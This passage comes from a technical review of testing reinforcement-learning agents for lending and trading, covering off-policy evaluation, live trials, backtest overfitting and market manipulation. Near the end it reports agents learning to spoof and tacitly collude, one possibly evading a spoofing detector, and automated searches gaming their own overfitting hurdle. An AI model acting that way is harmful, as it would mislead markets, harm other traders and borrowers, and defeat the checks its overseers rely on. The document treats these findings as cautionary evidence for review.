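The ratio is the same as the importance weight. Suppose loan officers quoted 6% in 98% of similar cases and 9% in the other 2%, and the fitted values are €100 for 6% and €140 for 9%. A policy that always quotes 9% then has a ratio of 1/0.02 = 50, and with α = 1 its adjusted value is 140 − (50 − 1) = €91. The officers' existing mix of rates carries no penalty and is worth €100.80, so the lender should keep it. If the officers had quoted 9% in a fifth of cases, the penalty would be €4 and the lender should switch to 9%.

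The choice also depends on α. At α = 0.5, the rarely quoted 9% rate would have the highest value, €115.50. By choosing α, a bank decides how much possible profit to give up to stay close to actions it has tried.

Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the estimated value of a policy is very likely to be no higher than its true value. The guarantee covers only the policy's average value, so estimates for individual actions can still be too high. It also assumes that the behaviour policy took each action at least some of the time, so overlap is still needed. The proof treats the recorded state as complete, so the guarantee doesn't protect against missing information like that in the collections simulation.

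Staying close to the records is a weakness when they contain many bad decisions. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained the algorithm on a mixture of expert and random actions in simulated walking and running tasks, and its performance fell as the share of random actions grew. This creates a trade-off for lenders, because random actions also make evaluation easier. A bank that has randomised many of its decisions should try other training methods too.

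### Khraishi and Okhrati's loan-pricing study

Khraishi and Okhrati applied conservative Q-learning to about 190,000 approved car-loan applications that an American online lender received between July 2002 and August 2004. The records include each applicant's credit score, the loan, the interest rate quoted and whether the applicant took the loan. They don't show who repaid. The researchers estimated each applicant's probability of default from her credit score with the help of another dataset, and assumed that the lender would lose half of its capital cost on a default. The reward was:

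expected profit = probability of acceptance × [(1 − PD) × (payments − capital cost) − PD × LGD × capital cost]

In this formula, the probability of default doesn't change with the interest rate. The reward therefore ignores that high rates tend to drive away safer applicants, which Khraishi and Okhrati describe as a distinctive feature of lending. Because their agent lowered rates on average, the reward may have understated the agent's benefits.

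The agent observed 16 facts about each application, including competitors' rates, and could quote any positive rate. The researchers trained it on applications up to May 2004 and tested it on the 21,471 from the next three months. They could not quote its rates to real applicants, and they found no information on how the lender had set its prices, which would have made importance weights hard to calculate. Instead, they fitted a logistic regression to predict whether an applicant would accept a given rate, and used it to calculate the expected profit from the agent's quotes.

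The researchers compared the agent with a standard price optimiser, which fits an acceptance model and then quotes each applicant the rate with the highest expected profit. They also repeated the evaluation with several other acceptance models.

| | Conservative Q-learning | Price optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Change in expected profit, main acceptance model | +21% | +34% |
| Range across acceptance models | +5% to +24% | −7% to +34% |
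| Average across acceptance models | +13% | +12.6% |
| Average size of price change | Under 15% | 24% |

The optimiser did best under the same kind of model it had used to choose its prices. On average, the two methods did equally well, but the agent's results varied less. The agent also changed prices less, lowering the average rate from 6.8% to 5.9%. When the researchers set the penalty close to zero, the agent's prices moved far from the lender's and it failed to learn an effective policy.

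A second experiment replaced the real acceptances of roughly 30,000 Californian applicants with simulated ones, so that the researchers could calculate the maximum possible profit. When the simulated applicants followed the optimiser's own formula, the optimiser earned 99.8% of the maximum, the agent 90.7% and the lender's old prices 74.5%. When groups of applicants responded differently to price, the agent earned 86.1% and the optimiser 83.4%. In two other tests in which the optimiser's formula was wrong, the agent led by about one percentage point, a small difference for an average of three training runs.

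The study supports using a conservative method when a lender has old records and doubts its model of demand. It doesn't show that planning ahead helps, because each step in the training data is a different applicant and the evaluation counts only the expected profit from each quote, without modelling any effect on later quotes. The main acceptance model also used the full dataset, including the three test months, so the test was not completely independent.

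### Testing in a simulator built from the same records

A bank can test long sequences of decisions in a simulator of its customers, but the test is partly circular if the bank fits the simulator to the same records. Where the records have no examples, the simulator's predictions are guesses. An agent trained in the simulator will learn to exploit guesses that are too favourable, and a test in the same simulator will show the same false profit. Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues tested their Rappi agent only on simulated outcomes, and Bousoulas and Grassitelli did the same with their agents at Advanzia.

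*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) demonstrates the danger with simulated patients. The researchers deliberately chose a treatment policy that was worse than the one that had produced the records. A form of importance weighting and a simulator fitted to the records both wrongly rated it as better.

Errors can also build up over time even when each month's prediction is correct on average. Suppose half of a bank's overdue customers have an 80% chance of paying in any month, and the other half never pay. A model that doesn't distinguish the two groups will correctly predict that 40% will pay in the first month. If it applies the same 40% chance to the remaining customers in the second month, it will predict that 64% pay within two months. The true figure is 48%, because most of those who didn't pay in the first month never will.

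*DECODE* (Prado, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of overstatement in a simulated collections problem, where a planner that chained monthly probabilities together overestimated how well its own plan would perform. For another planner, the researchers first made three changes to what it observed and how it searched, then replaced its fitted repayment model with the true one. The replacement raised the planner's score by 15.6% of the best possible result. The true model also used hidden borrower traits, so better fitting alone would not achieve the whole gain.

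Deployed systems can have this problem too. *Reinforcement Learning for Debt Pricing* (2025) describes a system that a large financial institution used to set discounts on overdue debt. The researchers trained it offline, with rewards based on estimates of customers' lifetime value, and report that it improved collections. Because those rewards are estimates from a model, a bank using a similar system should measure improvement by the cash it receives.

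Khraishi and Okhrati cite a much earlier system at Bank One, an American bank, that chose credit limit increases and interest rate cuts for cardholders. Its developers estimated that it raised annual profit by $75 million, or about 5%. They fitted transition probabilities to past data and solved for the best policy, so they too depended on a model of how customers would respond.

A bank can find some faults in a simulator by testing it on data held back from fitting. Fitting it to records up to the end of one year and comparing its predictions with the next year's results tests whether it still works as the economy changes. In Khraishi and Okhrati's data, the share of applicants who accepted their loans rose from 21% in the main training period to 25.7% in the test months. The bank should also hold back all records for some customers, because a simulator fitted to a customer's January records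 may predict her June records well by memorising her habits.

If the bank used the same lending rules throughout, a simulator can pass both checks and still predict poorly what would happen under different rules. A past policy change provides a better test. Suppose the bank lowered its minimum score for credit limit increases in 2023. It can fit the simulator to records from before the change, simulate the new minimum and compare the predictions with what happened.

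The economy may have changed in the same year, so the bank also needs a comparison group that the new rule did not affect. If defaults rose from 4% to 5.5% among newly eligible customers and from 4% to 4.6% in the comparison group, the rule probably added about 0.9 percentage points. A simulator that predicted a rise of 0.4 points would underestimate the effect of looser lending on defaults by more than half. Even a simulator that correctly predicts the effect of one past change could be wrong about larger increases or different customers.

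### Running a live trial

A live trial can begin with shadow running, in which the new policy makes a recommendation for every customer while the bank continues to follow its current policy. Shadow running can reveal missing data, software faults and extreme recommendations. It also shows how often the two policies differ, but not which is right when they do, because the bank never carries out the new policy's choice.

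The bank can randomly assign eligible customers to one policy or the other and compare the two groups, within the legal limits on experimenting with borrowers. Each customer should stay with the same policy throughout the trial, because the effects of a credit limit build up over several decisions. This also avoids having to multiply weights across decisions, since a customer who spends a year under the new policy provides direct evidence of its effects over that year, however many decisions it involves.

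The trial needs enough customers to detect a rise in default that would matter. For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation is:

customers per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the default rates under the current and new policies. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, which is the trial's power.

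| Default rate rises from 5% to | Customers needed per group |
|---|---|
| 5.25% | 122,000 |
| 5.5% | 31,000 |
| 6% | 8,200 |
| 7% | 2,200 |

Halving the difference a trial must detect roughly quadruples the number of customers it needs. A trial with 5,000 customers per group would detect a rise in the default rate from 5% to 5.5% only about one time in five. If it found no significant increase, the bank would learn very little about whether the policy is safe. At the losses in the earlier example, that half-point rise costs about €5 per customer, enough to cancel a modest gain in interest.

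Most customers contribute little to the comparison if the two policies usually agree. Suppose the policies disagree about one customer in ten, and the new policy raises default among those customers from 5% to 5.5%. Across all customers, the rise is only 0.05 percentage points, and the trial would need about three million customers per group to detect it. The bank can run a smaller trial by running both policies in the background and randomising each customer only when the policies first disagree about them. It would then need 31,000 customers per group, and could find those 62,000 among about 620,000 customers.

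The two groups also must not affect each other. If a collections agent sends more cases to the call centre, staff may have less time for customers in the other group. The new policy will then look better partly because it has worsened the old one's results. Reserving a fixed share of staff time for each group prevents this.

Sometimes a business cannot randomise by customer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a field experiment on Tmall, Alibaba's retail site, that lasted months and covered thousands of items. They could not legally show different customers different prices at the same time, so they compared similar products instead. They report that their agents significantly outperformed the company's pricing specialists. This evidence is weaker than a comparison of randomly assigned groups of customers, because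 demand for one product can rise for reasons unrelated to its price.

Their preparations are still useful for lenders. They first trained the agent on the specialists' past decisions and evaluated it on historical sales. During the experiment, they kept each price within the product's past price range. An agent that sets credit limits could start with a similarly narrow range.

A retailer can see the effect of a price within days, but a lender waits months for defaults to appear. Lenders commonly record a default only after 90 days of missed payments, so early results make loose lending look profitable. In the earlier example, suppose the €40 the bank earns from good customers arrives evenly over a year and nobody can default in the first three months. After one quarter, the policy would show a profit of about €10 per customer, even though it loses €12 over the year. An agent that kept training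 on those early results would learn to lend more.

The bank should fix the length of the trial before it starts, and compare customers who have spent the same time under each policy. Payments that are 30 days late can provide an early warning and trigger the bank's rules for returning to the old policy. But few late payments in the first months should not count as proof of success, because the group may still have more defaults by the end of the year.

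### Learning from a randomised credit limit increase

A bank can measure the effect of a single action by randomising it, as in the Turkish credit limit trial mentioned earlier, which Aydin published in 2022. The limit increase was worth about 145% of post-tax income, according to Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues. Because chance decided who received it, the difference in borrowing between the groups measures its effect.

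Another lender that ran such a trial could test a customer simulator by giving simulated customers the same credit limit increase and comparing the change in their borrowing with the trial's result. In the first quarter of the Turkish trial, borrowing rose by 0.11 lira for each extra lira of credit. If a simulator of those customers produced a rise of 0.3 lira, it would overstate the interest the bank could expect to earn, and an agent trained in it would probably raise too many limits.

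Trial records are also useful for off-policy evaluation, because the bank knows the probability of every action. If the bank in the earlier example had randomly given increases to half of its 10,000 customers instead of 2%, each of the 5,000 cases would have a weight of 2. With the same average results, the standard error would fall from €16 to about €3, and the bank could be confident that raising everyone's limit loses money. It could use the same records to evaluate policies that raise limits only for some customers, such as those who rarely miss a payment, although each estimate would depend on fewer cases.

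These estimates apply only to customers like those in the trial. The Turkish bank had already approved everyone who took part, so the results don't show what would happen if an agent raised limits for customers the bank would normally refuse. They also cover only one kind of increase, so they are weak evidence about the effect of several smaller ones. To measure the effect on default, a bank would have to withhold the increase from the second group until defaults had time to appear, which could take a year or more.

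## Testing a trading agent on past data and in simulated markets

A bank knows within hours what price it got for a share order, whereas a lender may wait a year to find out whether raising a credit limit was a mistake. Before risking any money, the bank can also test a trading agent on years of recorded prices, which is called a backtest. Backtests often overstate how well an agent will perform, partly because recorded prices don't respond to the agent's orders, and partly because a developer who tries enough versions will find one that did well by luck.

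### What a replay leaves out

The simplest backtest replays past prices. At each step, the software shows the agent the recorded prices, calculates the result of its trades and moves on to the next prices, whatever the agent did.

In RBC Borealis' example, an agent buying 2,250 shares has to pay more once it has taken the 500 on offer at 166.00. In a replay of past data, the next record may show the same 500 shares still on offer, because nobody bought them at the time. The agent could then take up to 500 shares at each step and fill the whole order at 166.00 in five steps, and the backtest would show no price impact.

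A developer can make the software track which shares the agent has taken, but the test still omits how other traders would have reacted. When they notice a large buyer, some raise their prices or cancel their offers, and others buy first, hoping to sell to it later. New sellers may also arrive and bring the price back down. The records show only what people did in a market without the agent, just as a lender's records don't show whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

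Orders that wait in the market are even harder to replay. Suppose the agent offers to buy at 165.99, and the records show someone selling 300 shares at that price. Whether the agent would have bought those shares depends on how many orders were ahead of it in the queue, and on whether another buyer would have responded by bidding 166.00. A backtest that assumes every such order is filled underestimates the cost of trading this way.

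### Execution agents and portfolio agents

An execution agent carries out orders that someone else has chosen, and a large broker may handle thousands of such orders a month. Much of the result of any one order is due to luck, but this mostly averages out over thousands of orders. Price impact, the effect of the agent's own trades on the price, is harder to test because a replay of past data omits it.

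A portfolio agent chooses what to hold, so its profit depends on predicting prices. It may trade so little that a replay of past data gives nearly the same prices it would have faced in the real market. But the replay produces only one history of gains and losses, which makes it hard to tell skill from luck.

Investors usually judge such a history by its Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of those returns. A portfolio that beats the risk-free rate by 8% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.8. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of years of data, or about 0.45 for five years. With the error rates used for the lending trials above, a bank would need about 31 years of data to detect a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

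### The best of many backtests

Developers rarely test one strategy. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how good the best of N independent strategies will look on average if none of them has any skill:

expected best Sharpe ratio ≈ [(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))] / √years

Here Z⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, e is about 2.718, and γ is a constant of about 0.577, unrelated to the discount factor. For 1,000 strategies, the part in square brackets is about 3.25. Over five years of data, the best of them would have an expected Sharpe ratio of about 1.45, which many investors would consider excellent. With one year of data, the best of only ten strategies would have an expected Sharpe ratio of 1.57. To keep the expected best Sharpe ratio below 1 with five years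 of data, a developer can try no more than 45 strategies.

Reinforcement learning makes it easy to exceed that number. A developer chooses the algorithm, reward, inputs, network size, learning rate and discount factor, and each combination they test is another trial. The formula overstates the effect when the trials are similar, because 1,000 slight variations on one agent might amount to only a few dozen independent strategies.

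Keeping back some data for a final test helps only if the developer uses that data once. A developer who checks 50 agents on the same held-back year and keeps the winner has used that year to choose the agent, so it no longer provides an independent test. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) add in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* that experienced researchers already know how markets moved in the held-back period and may unintentionally let that knowledge influence their designs.

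### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned this reasoning into a correction for a reported result:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) / 4 × SR²)]

SR is the strategy's daily Sharpe ratio, T is the number of days, and SR₀ is the daily Sharpe ratio that the best of the trials would reach by luck. Φ converts the result into a probability, and researchers commonly look for at least 0.95. Occasional large losses make skewness negative and kurtosis high, which increases the denominator. If SR exceeds SR₀, this lowers the probability toward 0.5.

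The deflated Sharpe ratio can be worked out for a stock-picking system that doesn't use reinforcement learning. *Machine Learning Enhanced Multi-Factor Quantitative Trading* (2025) reports an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.63 over 756 trading days, after trying about 50 configurations, and a hurdle of 0.93. Dividing both ratios by √252, for the trading days in a year, gives daily values of 0.103 and 0.059. Multiplying the difference, 0.044, by √755 gives about 1.21. Adjusting for skewness and kurtosis reduces this to about 1.18, which the standard normal cumulative distribution function, Φ, converts to a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.88.

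The paper reports a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.978, which passes the usual threshold, but the published inputs give 0.88, which fails. The hurdle of 0.93 may also be too low. For 50 independent strategies over three years, the formula for the expected best Sharpe ratio gives 1.31, which would reduce the deflated ratio to about 0.70. A reviewer can do this check on a spreadsheet.

A correct value of 0.95 means that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio was at the hurdle would do worse than the observed result 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that the tested strategy has a 95% chance of being skilful. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists confusing the two among five common errors.

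The correction also depends on an accurate count of trials. The system in *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), which uses a language model to search for trading strategies, automatically records every distinct strategy it evaluates, so nobody has to estimate the number afterwards. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) counted 545 trials and had only 139 test days, so the hurdle for one strategy was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized. None of the strategies came close to passing. The hurdle is probably too strict, since most of the trials measured something other than a Sharpe ratio, but 139 days were too few to support even a much weaker claim.

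A bank should calculate the deflated Sharpe ratio after the search and keep it out of the agent's reward. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) studies how automated searches can exploit this correction when they apply it to themselves. One possible way is to lower the hurdle, the Sharpe ratio a strategy must beat, which often depends on how much the trials' Sharpe ratios vary. A search that adds hundreds of near-copies of one strategy reduces that variation and can lower the hurdle without finding a better strategy.

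### The probability of backtest overfitting

The deflated Sharpe ratio is a test of a single strategy. To assess the process that selected the strategy, a bank can estimate the probability of backtest overfitting, which is the chance that the version with the best results on one part of the data will rank below the median version on the rest.

To estimate the probability of overfitting, a developer records the daily returns of every version of the agent and cuts the history into an even number of blocks. With four blocks, A to D, there are six ways to choose two of them. For each choice, the developer finds the best version on those two blocks, then looks up its rank on the other two. If the winner on A and B comes 31st out of 50 on C and D, it has fallen below the median. If the winner falls below the median in two of the six cases, the estimated probability of overfitting is 33%. With 16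 blocks there are 12,870 cases, which allow a much finer estimate.

Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a selection process if its estimated probability of overfitting is above 5%. They also warn that a strategy can pass this test and still lose money, because the method compares versions only with one another. If every version is bad, the least bad one may consistently rank first. They therefore recommend also reporting how often the selected version lost money on the blocks of data not used to select it.

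### Overfitting tests in the 2022 cryptocurrency crash

Gort, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading*, applied this method to agents that trade ten cryptocurrencies. They trained the agents on five-minute prices from February to April 2022 and tested them on prices from May and June, when the market crashed twice. The crashes also tested how the agents would cope with conditions unlike those in training.

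Gort and colleagues used three standard algorithms, PPO, TD3 and SAC, and tried 50 of 2,700 possible combinations of settings for each. They also trained two more PPO agents, whose settings they chose by conventional methods. The walk-forward method tests each combination on a single later stretch of data, while K-fold tests it on several stretches in turn. They rejected any agent whose probability of overfitting was 10% or more.

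| | Probability of overfitting | Return, May–June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 8.0% | −35.0% |
| PPO, K-fold | 7.9% | −55.5% |
| TD3 | 9.6% | −59.1% |
| PPO, walk-forward | 17.5% (rejected) | −49.4% |
| SAC | 21.3% (rejected) | −59.5% |
| Equal amounts of all ten currencies | – | −47.8% |
| Market index | – | −50.8% |

The table in Gort and colleagues' paper gives little support to their conclusion that less overfitted agents earn higher returns. The K-fold agent had the lowest probability of overfitting but lost more than the walk-forward agent, which failed the overfitting test. PPO and the K-fold agent had almost the same probability of overfitting, but their returns differed by more than 20 percentage points. Of the three agents that passed, two did worse than holding equal amounts of the ten currencies. No agent would have passed at the customary 5% threshold.

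PPO's advantage over the equal-weight portfolio is also doubtful. The agents sold everything whenever an index of cryptocurrency volatility rose above 90.1, a rule that the equal-weight portfolio did not have. Gort and colleagues set that threshold by averaging the index over the two crash weeks, both in the test period, so the rule relied on information that no trader had in advance. They included a fee of 0.3% per trade but assumed that every order went through at the market price, which is least realistic in a crash.

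The training period was so short that an agent could score well by luck. With 87 days of data, the best of 50 independent agents with no skill would have an expected annual Sharpe ratio of about 4.7. The figure for the actual agents would be lower, because agents trained with the same algorithm on the same prices tend to behave alike.

### Simulated order-book markets

Unlike a replay of past data, a simulator can include other traders who respond to the agent's orders. The best-known open simulator is ABIDES, in which Hafsi and Vittori trained their execution agent. Byrd, Hybinette and Balch (2019) introduced it because trading firms kept their own simulators private.

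ABIDES simulates an exchange and up to tens of thousands of traders. The exchange keeps an order book, the list of offers to buy and sell at each price, and matches new orders against it. Traders communicate with the exchange only through messages, which take time to arrive, so a trader with a slow connection may order shares that somebody else has already bought. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in a Realistic Limit Order Book Market Simulation* (2020) describes delays for the time a trader spends calculating and a clock that runs in nanoseconds.

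The simulated traders follow fairly simple rules. In *Similarity metrics for Different Market Scenarios in Abides* (2021), for example, each retail trader places one order a day and accepts the best price available. Other traders can use reinforcement learning. A developer can also feed in a historical order book so that simulated traders act alongside recorded orders, but the recorded orders don't change in response. *ABIDES-Gym* (2021) connects the simulator to Gym, a standard interface for training agents.

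Developers usually judge a simulated market's realism by comparing its statistics with those of real markets, such as the gap between the best buying and selling prices, the volume on offer, and how often prices jump. These comparisons are necessary, but they describe the market when the agent isn't trading, so a simulator can pass them all and still respond wrongly to a large order.

A more relevant check is to run the same simulated day twice, with and without an extra order, and treat the difference in price as the order's impact. Byrd and colleagues used experiments in the ABIDES simulator to develop a model of market impact. A bank could compare the simulated impact with the measured impact of its own past orders of similar size. If orders for 1% of the day's volume typically moved real prices by 5 basis points but move simulated prices by only 2, an agent trained in the simulator will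 trade too fast.

### From the simulator to the live market

A modest error in estimating price impact can reverse the ranking of two trading policies. Suppose that in the simulator a fast policy costs 6 basis points in price impact and 1 in adverse market movement, while a slow one costs 3 and 5. The fast policy is cheaper, at 7 basis points in total against 8. If real impact is 50% larger, the slow policy is cheaper, at 9.5 against 10. The bank can check for such reversals before release by testing the trained agent in markets with larger impact, slower connections and fewer offers than in training. If the agent beats its benchmark at only one level of impact, the bank needs to measure impact better before it relies on the result.

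Real traders can also respond in ways that the simulated ones never did. *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* (2023) uses the ABIDES market simulator to study attacks that reach an agent through the order book it observes. Replaying past data cannot test such attacks because the traders in it do not react to the agent.

There is little published evidence on how well trading agents perform when they move from simulation to live markets. Aiden and LOXM both made this move, but the banks' public accounts don't compare the simulated results with the live ones, so they don't show how much of the simulated advantage remained in live trading.

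### Language models tuned for trading

Some developers now use reinforcement learning to tune language models for trading, and base the reward partly on later price changes. *Trading-R1* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) starts from Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. The tuned model reads prices, company accounts, news and economic data about one share or fund, writes a long investment case, and ends with one of five recommendations, from strong sell to strong buy.

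The reward has components for the structure of the case, its use of evidence and the recommendation. To score the recommendation, the researchers calculate the return on a smoothed price over the next 3, 7 and 15 days, and divide each return by its recent volatility. The signal is the weighted sum of the three results, with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. For example, if the results are 1, 1.5 and 2, the signal is 0.3 + 0.75 + 0.4 = 1.45. The top 15% of signals count as strong buys, the next 32% as buys, the next 38% as holds, the next 12% as sells and the bottom 3% as strong sells. In training, the model writes several answers to the same input and learns to favour those that score above the group's average.

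Those proportions favour buying by about three to one. Xiao and colleagues justify this with the long-term growth of the large companies they chose, and admit that training on such companies in a rising market biased the model towards buying.

Xiao and colleagues tested the model on six shares and funds from June to August 2024, and describe that period as excluded from training. But the training data runs from January 2024 to May 2025, so it includes the nine months after the test. A model trained on early-2025 news about Nvidia's success may favour Nvidia when tested on June 2024. Training examples from late May 2024 may also have used June prices in their labels, unless the researchers left a gap before the test period. Alibaba released the base model in April 2025, so its original training text could also have covered the test period. The researchers gave the model only information available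 on each trading day, but this doesn't remove what it had already learned.

Trading-R1's results are weaker than the paper's description of them. The model had the highest Sharpe ratio among 13 models on only two of the six assets, and on Nvidia it tied with a version trained without reinforcement learning. The paper gives Trading-R1's Nvidia Sharpe ratio as 2.72 in a table but 1.88 in the text. Trading-R1 did better than the version without reinforcement learning on the other five assets, which is the paper's best evidence that reinforcement learning helped.

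Over three months, however, an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 2. If 13 independent models had no skill, the best would still be expected to score above 3 on any one asset, higher than any result in the paper. That figure is somewhat high because models trading the same share are not fully independent, but the test is far too short to rank them. The main text gives no trading costs and doesn't compare the model with holding each asset. Xiao and colleagues advise against using the model for high-stakes decisions and recommend it mainly for research support.

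*Alpha-R1* (2025), a later system that uses a tuned language model to choose among trading signals, reports both corrections for overfitting. At the highest estimate of the number of trials, some deflated Sharpe ratios fall below 0.95. The researchers attribute this to having only one year of test data, and rely instead on paired comparisons with other strategies. A short test period does make 0.95 hard to reach. If a developer had tried 100 independent strategies, one would need an annual Sharpe ratio of about 4.2 to reach it on one year of data. But it also means that one year is too short to settle whether the results come from overfitting. Paired comparisons remove market movements that affect both strategies, but don't correct for how many versions the developers tried.

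### What a reviewer should require

Before development starts, the bank should set aside a test period and give the data to someone outside the development team. The team then submits one frozen agent and gets one result. For a language model, the test period should begin after the training data ends for every model involved, including any that wrote its training examples. A future period is safest. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results for the following six months.

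The test result should account for fees, the gap between buying and selling prices, and price impact. Replacing the whole portfolio every week, at a cost of 0.1% on each sale and each purchase, uses up 10.4% of the portfolio's value a year. The reviewer should also see the result at double the assumed costs, because the estimate of price impact is usually the least certain of the three.

The team should report results from several random starting points. If it submits the best of ten runs, it should add all ten to the number of trials used to calculate the deflated Sharpe ratio. The team can compare an execution agent with trading in equal slices or following the Almgren-Chriss schedule, and a portfolio agent with holding equal amounts of each asset. The benchmark should follow the same safety rules as the agent, which the equal-weight portfolio in the cryptocurrency test did not.

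The bank should also test the agent on periods of market stress, and should set any rule for stopping it before the tests begin. Replaying a past crash shows how the agent reacts to falling prices, but not how its own selling would affect prices when buyers have withdrawn. The bank should therefore also run the agent in a simulator with most of the buy orders removed.

A second team should then repeat the backtest with different software. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) points out that the same strategy can have materially different Sharpe ratios in different backtesting programs, even if it passes every correction for the number of trials.

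An execution agent that passes can start on small live orders. The bank should randomly assign each eligible order to the agent or to its existing algorithm, and measure both against the arrival price. If the cost of an order has a standard deviation of 50 basis points, the bank needs about 9,800 orders in each group to detect an average saving of 2 basis points, with the error rates used earlier. Detecting a saving of 1 basis point would take about 39,000 in each group. The two groups shouldn't trade the same share at the same time, because one group's orders would change the other's prices.

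A bank can learn little about the cost of large orders from small ones. Under the square-root model of impact, an order 100 times as large moves the price ten times as far. Other traders are also more likely to notice a larger order. The bank therefore has to repeat the comparison as it lets the agent handle larger orders.

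## Checking for market manipulation and collusion

A trading agent can pass every profitability test and still trade illegally. Its reward usually counts only gains, losses and trading costs, so it treats profit from misleading other people the same as profit from good trading. In simulations, agents have learned to manipulate prices and to avoid competing with one another without being programmed to do either. A bank therefore has to check for manipulation and collusion directly.

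### How an agent can learn to spoof

Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, usually to create a false impression of supply or demand. Suppose a trader owns 1,000 shares priced at $10.00 and offers to buy 50,000 more at $9.99. Other traders see what looks like heavy demand and raise their bids to $10.05. The trader sells her shares at that price, gaining $50, and cancels the large order before anyone fills it.

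Buying, bidding, cancelling and selling are each lawful, but an agent that can do all four can learn the harmful sequence through the ordinary Q-learning update. The sale produces the reward, and the update credits part of it to the earlier false bid, just as the New York tax system credited a warrant with money from a later levy.

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) calculates when spoofing would be the best policy in a very small model. A trader moves around a grid in which each square is a portfolio, and tries to reach the most profitable one. A shortage of sellers blocks one square. From one starting point, an honest trader needs four steps to go around the blocked square, while a spoofer can move the blockage and arrive in two. When every step carried the same penalty, spoofing was among the best actions in most squares.

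The researchers then added a fine that raised the cost of each manipulative action from 1 to 4.53, and spoofing disappeared from the best policy. That cost is barely high enough, because if the trader earns 1 at every step after reaching the target, spoofing stops being worthwhile at about 4.52. In the model, every manipulative action is fined. If regulators caught only one in ten, the fine would have to be about 35 to have the same effect.

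Making spoofing less reliable did not eliminate it, even when spoofing shifted the block only 10% of the time. But most of the remaining spoofing moves went in the same direction as honest ones, where the trader had little need to manipulate the market. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues also chose a grid in which manipulation could be profitable, and say that it might not be in others. They gave the trader spoofing as a ready-made action and solved the model exactly, so they did not test whether an agent would discover spoofing on its own.

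### Byrd's experiment and two remedies

In *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022), a Q-learning agent learned to spoof after ten simulated days of training, though it was given only the separate steps of spoofing as actions. It traded in the ABIDES market simulator alongside 1,000 traders with their own views of the share's value and ten fast traders who predicted prices from the order book. Its reward was the profit on each completed trade, less a small fee for every request to the exchange.

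To measure this, Byrd wrote a spoofing program by hand and trained a neural network to recognise it from sequences of 20 orders and cancellations. The detector gives each sequence a score between 0 and 1. On about 522,000 sequences held back from training, it missed one case of spoofing and raised 36 false alarms.

Byrd then used the detector to discourage spoofing in two ways. Reward shaping multiplies the profit from a trade by one minus the detector's score, so a $1,000 profit with a score of 0.8 counts as $200. Before each choice, action reranking scores the sequence that each possible action would complete and scales down the value of suspicious actions, so the agent picks them less often. It does not change the reward.

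| Agent | Average daily profit | Average detector score | Average daily result of the order-book traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fixed rule | $517 | 0.000 | −$1,654 |
| Q-learning, unable to leave or cancel orders | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Q-learning, unrestricted | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Q-learning with reward shaping | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |
| Q-learning with action reranking | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

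The two remedies cost the agent about two-thirds of its profit. Byrd concludes that it stayed profitable without learning to spoof, but the order-book traders' losses in the last column make that doubtful. They were still about 50 times as large as alongside honest agents. The fastest of these traders earned about $2,000 a day when the agent was honest and lost more than $10,000 a day under either remedy, much as it did against a fixed spoofing rule. The agent may have found a form of manipulation that the detector, trained on a single hand-written program, did not flag. Byrd accepts that the method can only inhibit behaviour the detector flags.

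The reranking formula can also favor actions it is meant to penalize, because it multiplies an action's value by one minus the score, which makes a negative value less negative. If two actions are both worth −2 and the detector gives one of them a score of 1, that action's value rises to zero and the agent becomes more likely to choose it. Subtracting a penalty would avoid this.

### Tacit collusion between two lenders

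Firms collude tacitly when they keep prices high without agreeing to do so. Suppose two banks offer the same loan and can each charge 6% or 8%. The table gives their quarterly profits in millions of euros.

| | Bank B charges 6% | Bank B charges 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A charges 6% | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 22, B earns 2 |
| Bank A charges 8% | A earns 2, B earns 22 | A earns 15, B earns 15 |

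In a single quarter, each bank earns more by charging 6%, whatever the other charges. Over many quarters, each can charge 8% until the other undercuts it, and 6% from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying at 8% is worth 15 / (1 − 0.9) = €150 million to each bank. Undercutting earns €22 million once and €10 million a quarter afterwards, which is worth €112 million. The threat of lower profits keeps both rates high, and borrowers pay more. With a discount factor below about 0.58, undercutting would be worth more than staying at 8%.

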